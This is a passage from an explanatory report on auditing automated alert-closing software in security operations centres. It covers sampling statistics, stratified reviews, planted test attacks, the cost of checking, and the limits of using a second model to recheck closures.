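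A sample of closed alerts measures the share of them that came from attacks, while managers usually want to know what share of attack alerts the software closes. Suppose the software closes 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is from an attack, and analysts find one more attack alert in the open queue. Only 0.01 per cent of closures are wrong, but the software has closed half of the attack alerts.

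The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack. If they catch only 54 per cent, as in the phishing trial, the upper limit for a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.8 per cent, or 184 misses in 10,000 closures. The result applies only to the period sampled. Attack alerts tend to arrive in clusters, as they did at the Illinois centre, so a clean audit of a quiet month would reveal little about how the software performs during an attack.

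### Stratified samples and planted attacks

A stratified sample divides closed alerts into groups and takes a set number from each, so a SOC can check more of the closures it considers riskiest. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 closures concern important machines or new types of alert. A simple random sample of 300 from all the closures would include only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were harmless, up to about 90 of the 500 could still be attacks.

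If reviewers instead take 150 alerts from the 500 and 150 from the remaining 9,500, and find no attacks, the upper limit for the smaller group is only about eight attacks. But the limit for the larger group rises from about 100 to about 190. Stratification therefore strengthens the evidence where the SOC expects trouble and weakens it elsewhere. Every group still needs some reviews, because an intruder may well be hiding among the alerts that everyone considers routine.

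Planted attacks avoid the problem that real ones are rare. A tester safely imitates an intruder's actions on the network, and the SOC checks whether an alert appears, how it ranks and what happens to it. If the software shows analysts all 60 of 60 planted attacks, the SOC can be 95 per cent confident that the software would miss no more than about 5 per cent of attacks like them. Random sampling might take years to give such a direct answer.

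These tests can also reveal suppression, which a sample of closed alerts cannot show. A tester can imitate an attack that an exclusion might hide and see whether the rule fires. If no alert appears, the SOC can trace the failure to a missing log, a rule or an exclusion.

Test results apply only to attacks like those tested, which is a serious limitation. Sixty tests of three techniques amount to little more than three tests if the software treats every repetition the same way. Testers may also choose well-known techniques that the vendor has already prepared for. If analysts recognise a test, their response is weak evidence of how they would handle a real intruder. Random reviews may find something that nobody thought to test.

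### The cost of checking

Reading 300 closed alerts a day takes 25 hours, or about three full shifts. Reading all 10,000 would take 833 hours, so the audit takes 3 per cent of the time that automatic closure appears to save. But few SOCs would have hired the 104 analysts needed to read them all, so in practice the reviewers' time comes from the open queue, where the same 25 hours would cover 300 alerts that the software flagged as suspicious.

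Supporters of full automation can therefore argue that the audit causes missed attacks. If one in 100 of those suspicious alerts is real, the reviewers leave three attack alerts unread each day to check closures that are nearly all harmless. The counterargument is that reading an alert deals with one case, while an audit that uncovers a bad exclusion or a faulty model can prevent the same mistake for months. The audit is more useful soon after a software change, and less so when nothing has changed and recent tests went well.

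Automation can also do much of the checking. If the AIDA method matched the cost and false-alarm rate from its own test, a second review of all 10,000 closures would cost about $1,100 a day and give analysts about 120 alerts to read, which would take ten hours. This would take less analyst time than the random audit and cover every closure. None of the laws described here expressly requires a person to read every alert, so a SOC could reasonably choose this approach.

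However, a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes, especially if both learned from the same analysts or search the same incomplete logs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the SOC would still need people to review some of the closures that both models accept. With little effort, the SOC can plant attacks to test whether the second model catches what the first one misses.

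A SOC with one analyst per shift cannot spend 25 analyst-hours a day on an audit. It could review ten closed alerts a day, which would take 50 minutes and cover 300 alerts in a month. It could also plant a few test attacks after each change to a model, threshold or exclusion. The monthly result would give the person who approved the threshold some evidence from before a breach, though it would not prove that the software is safe.
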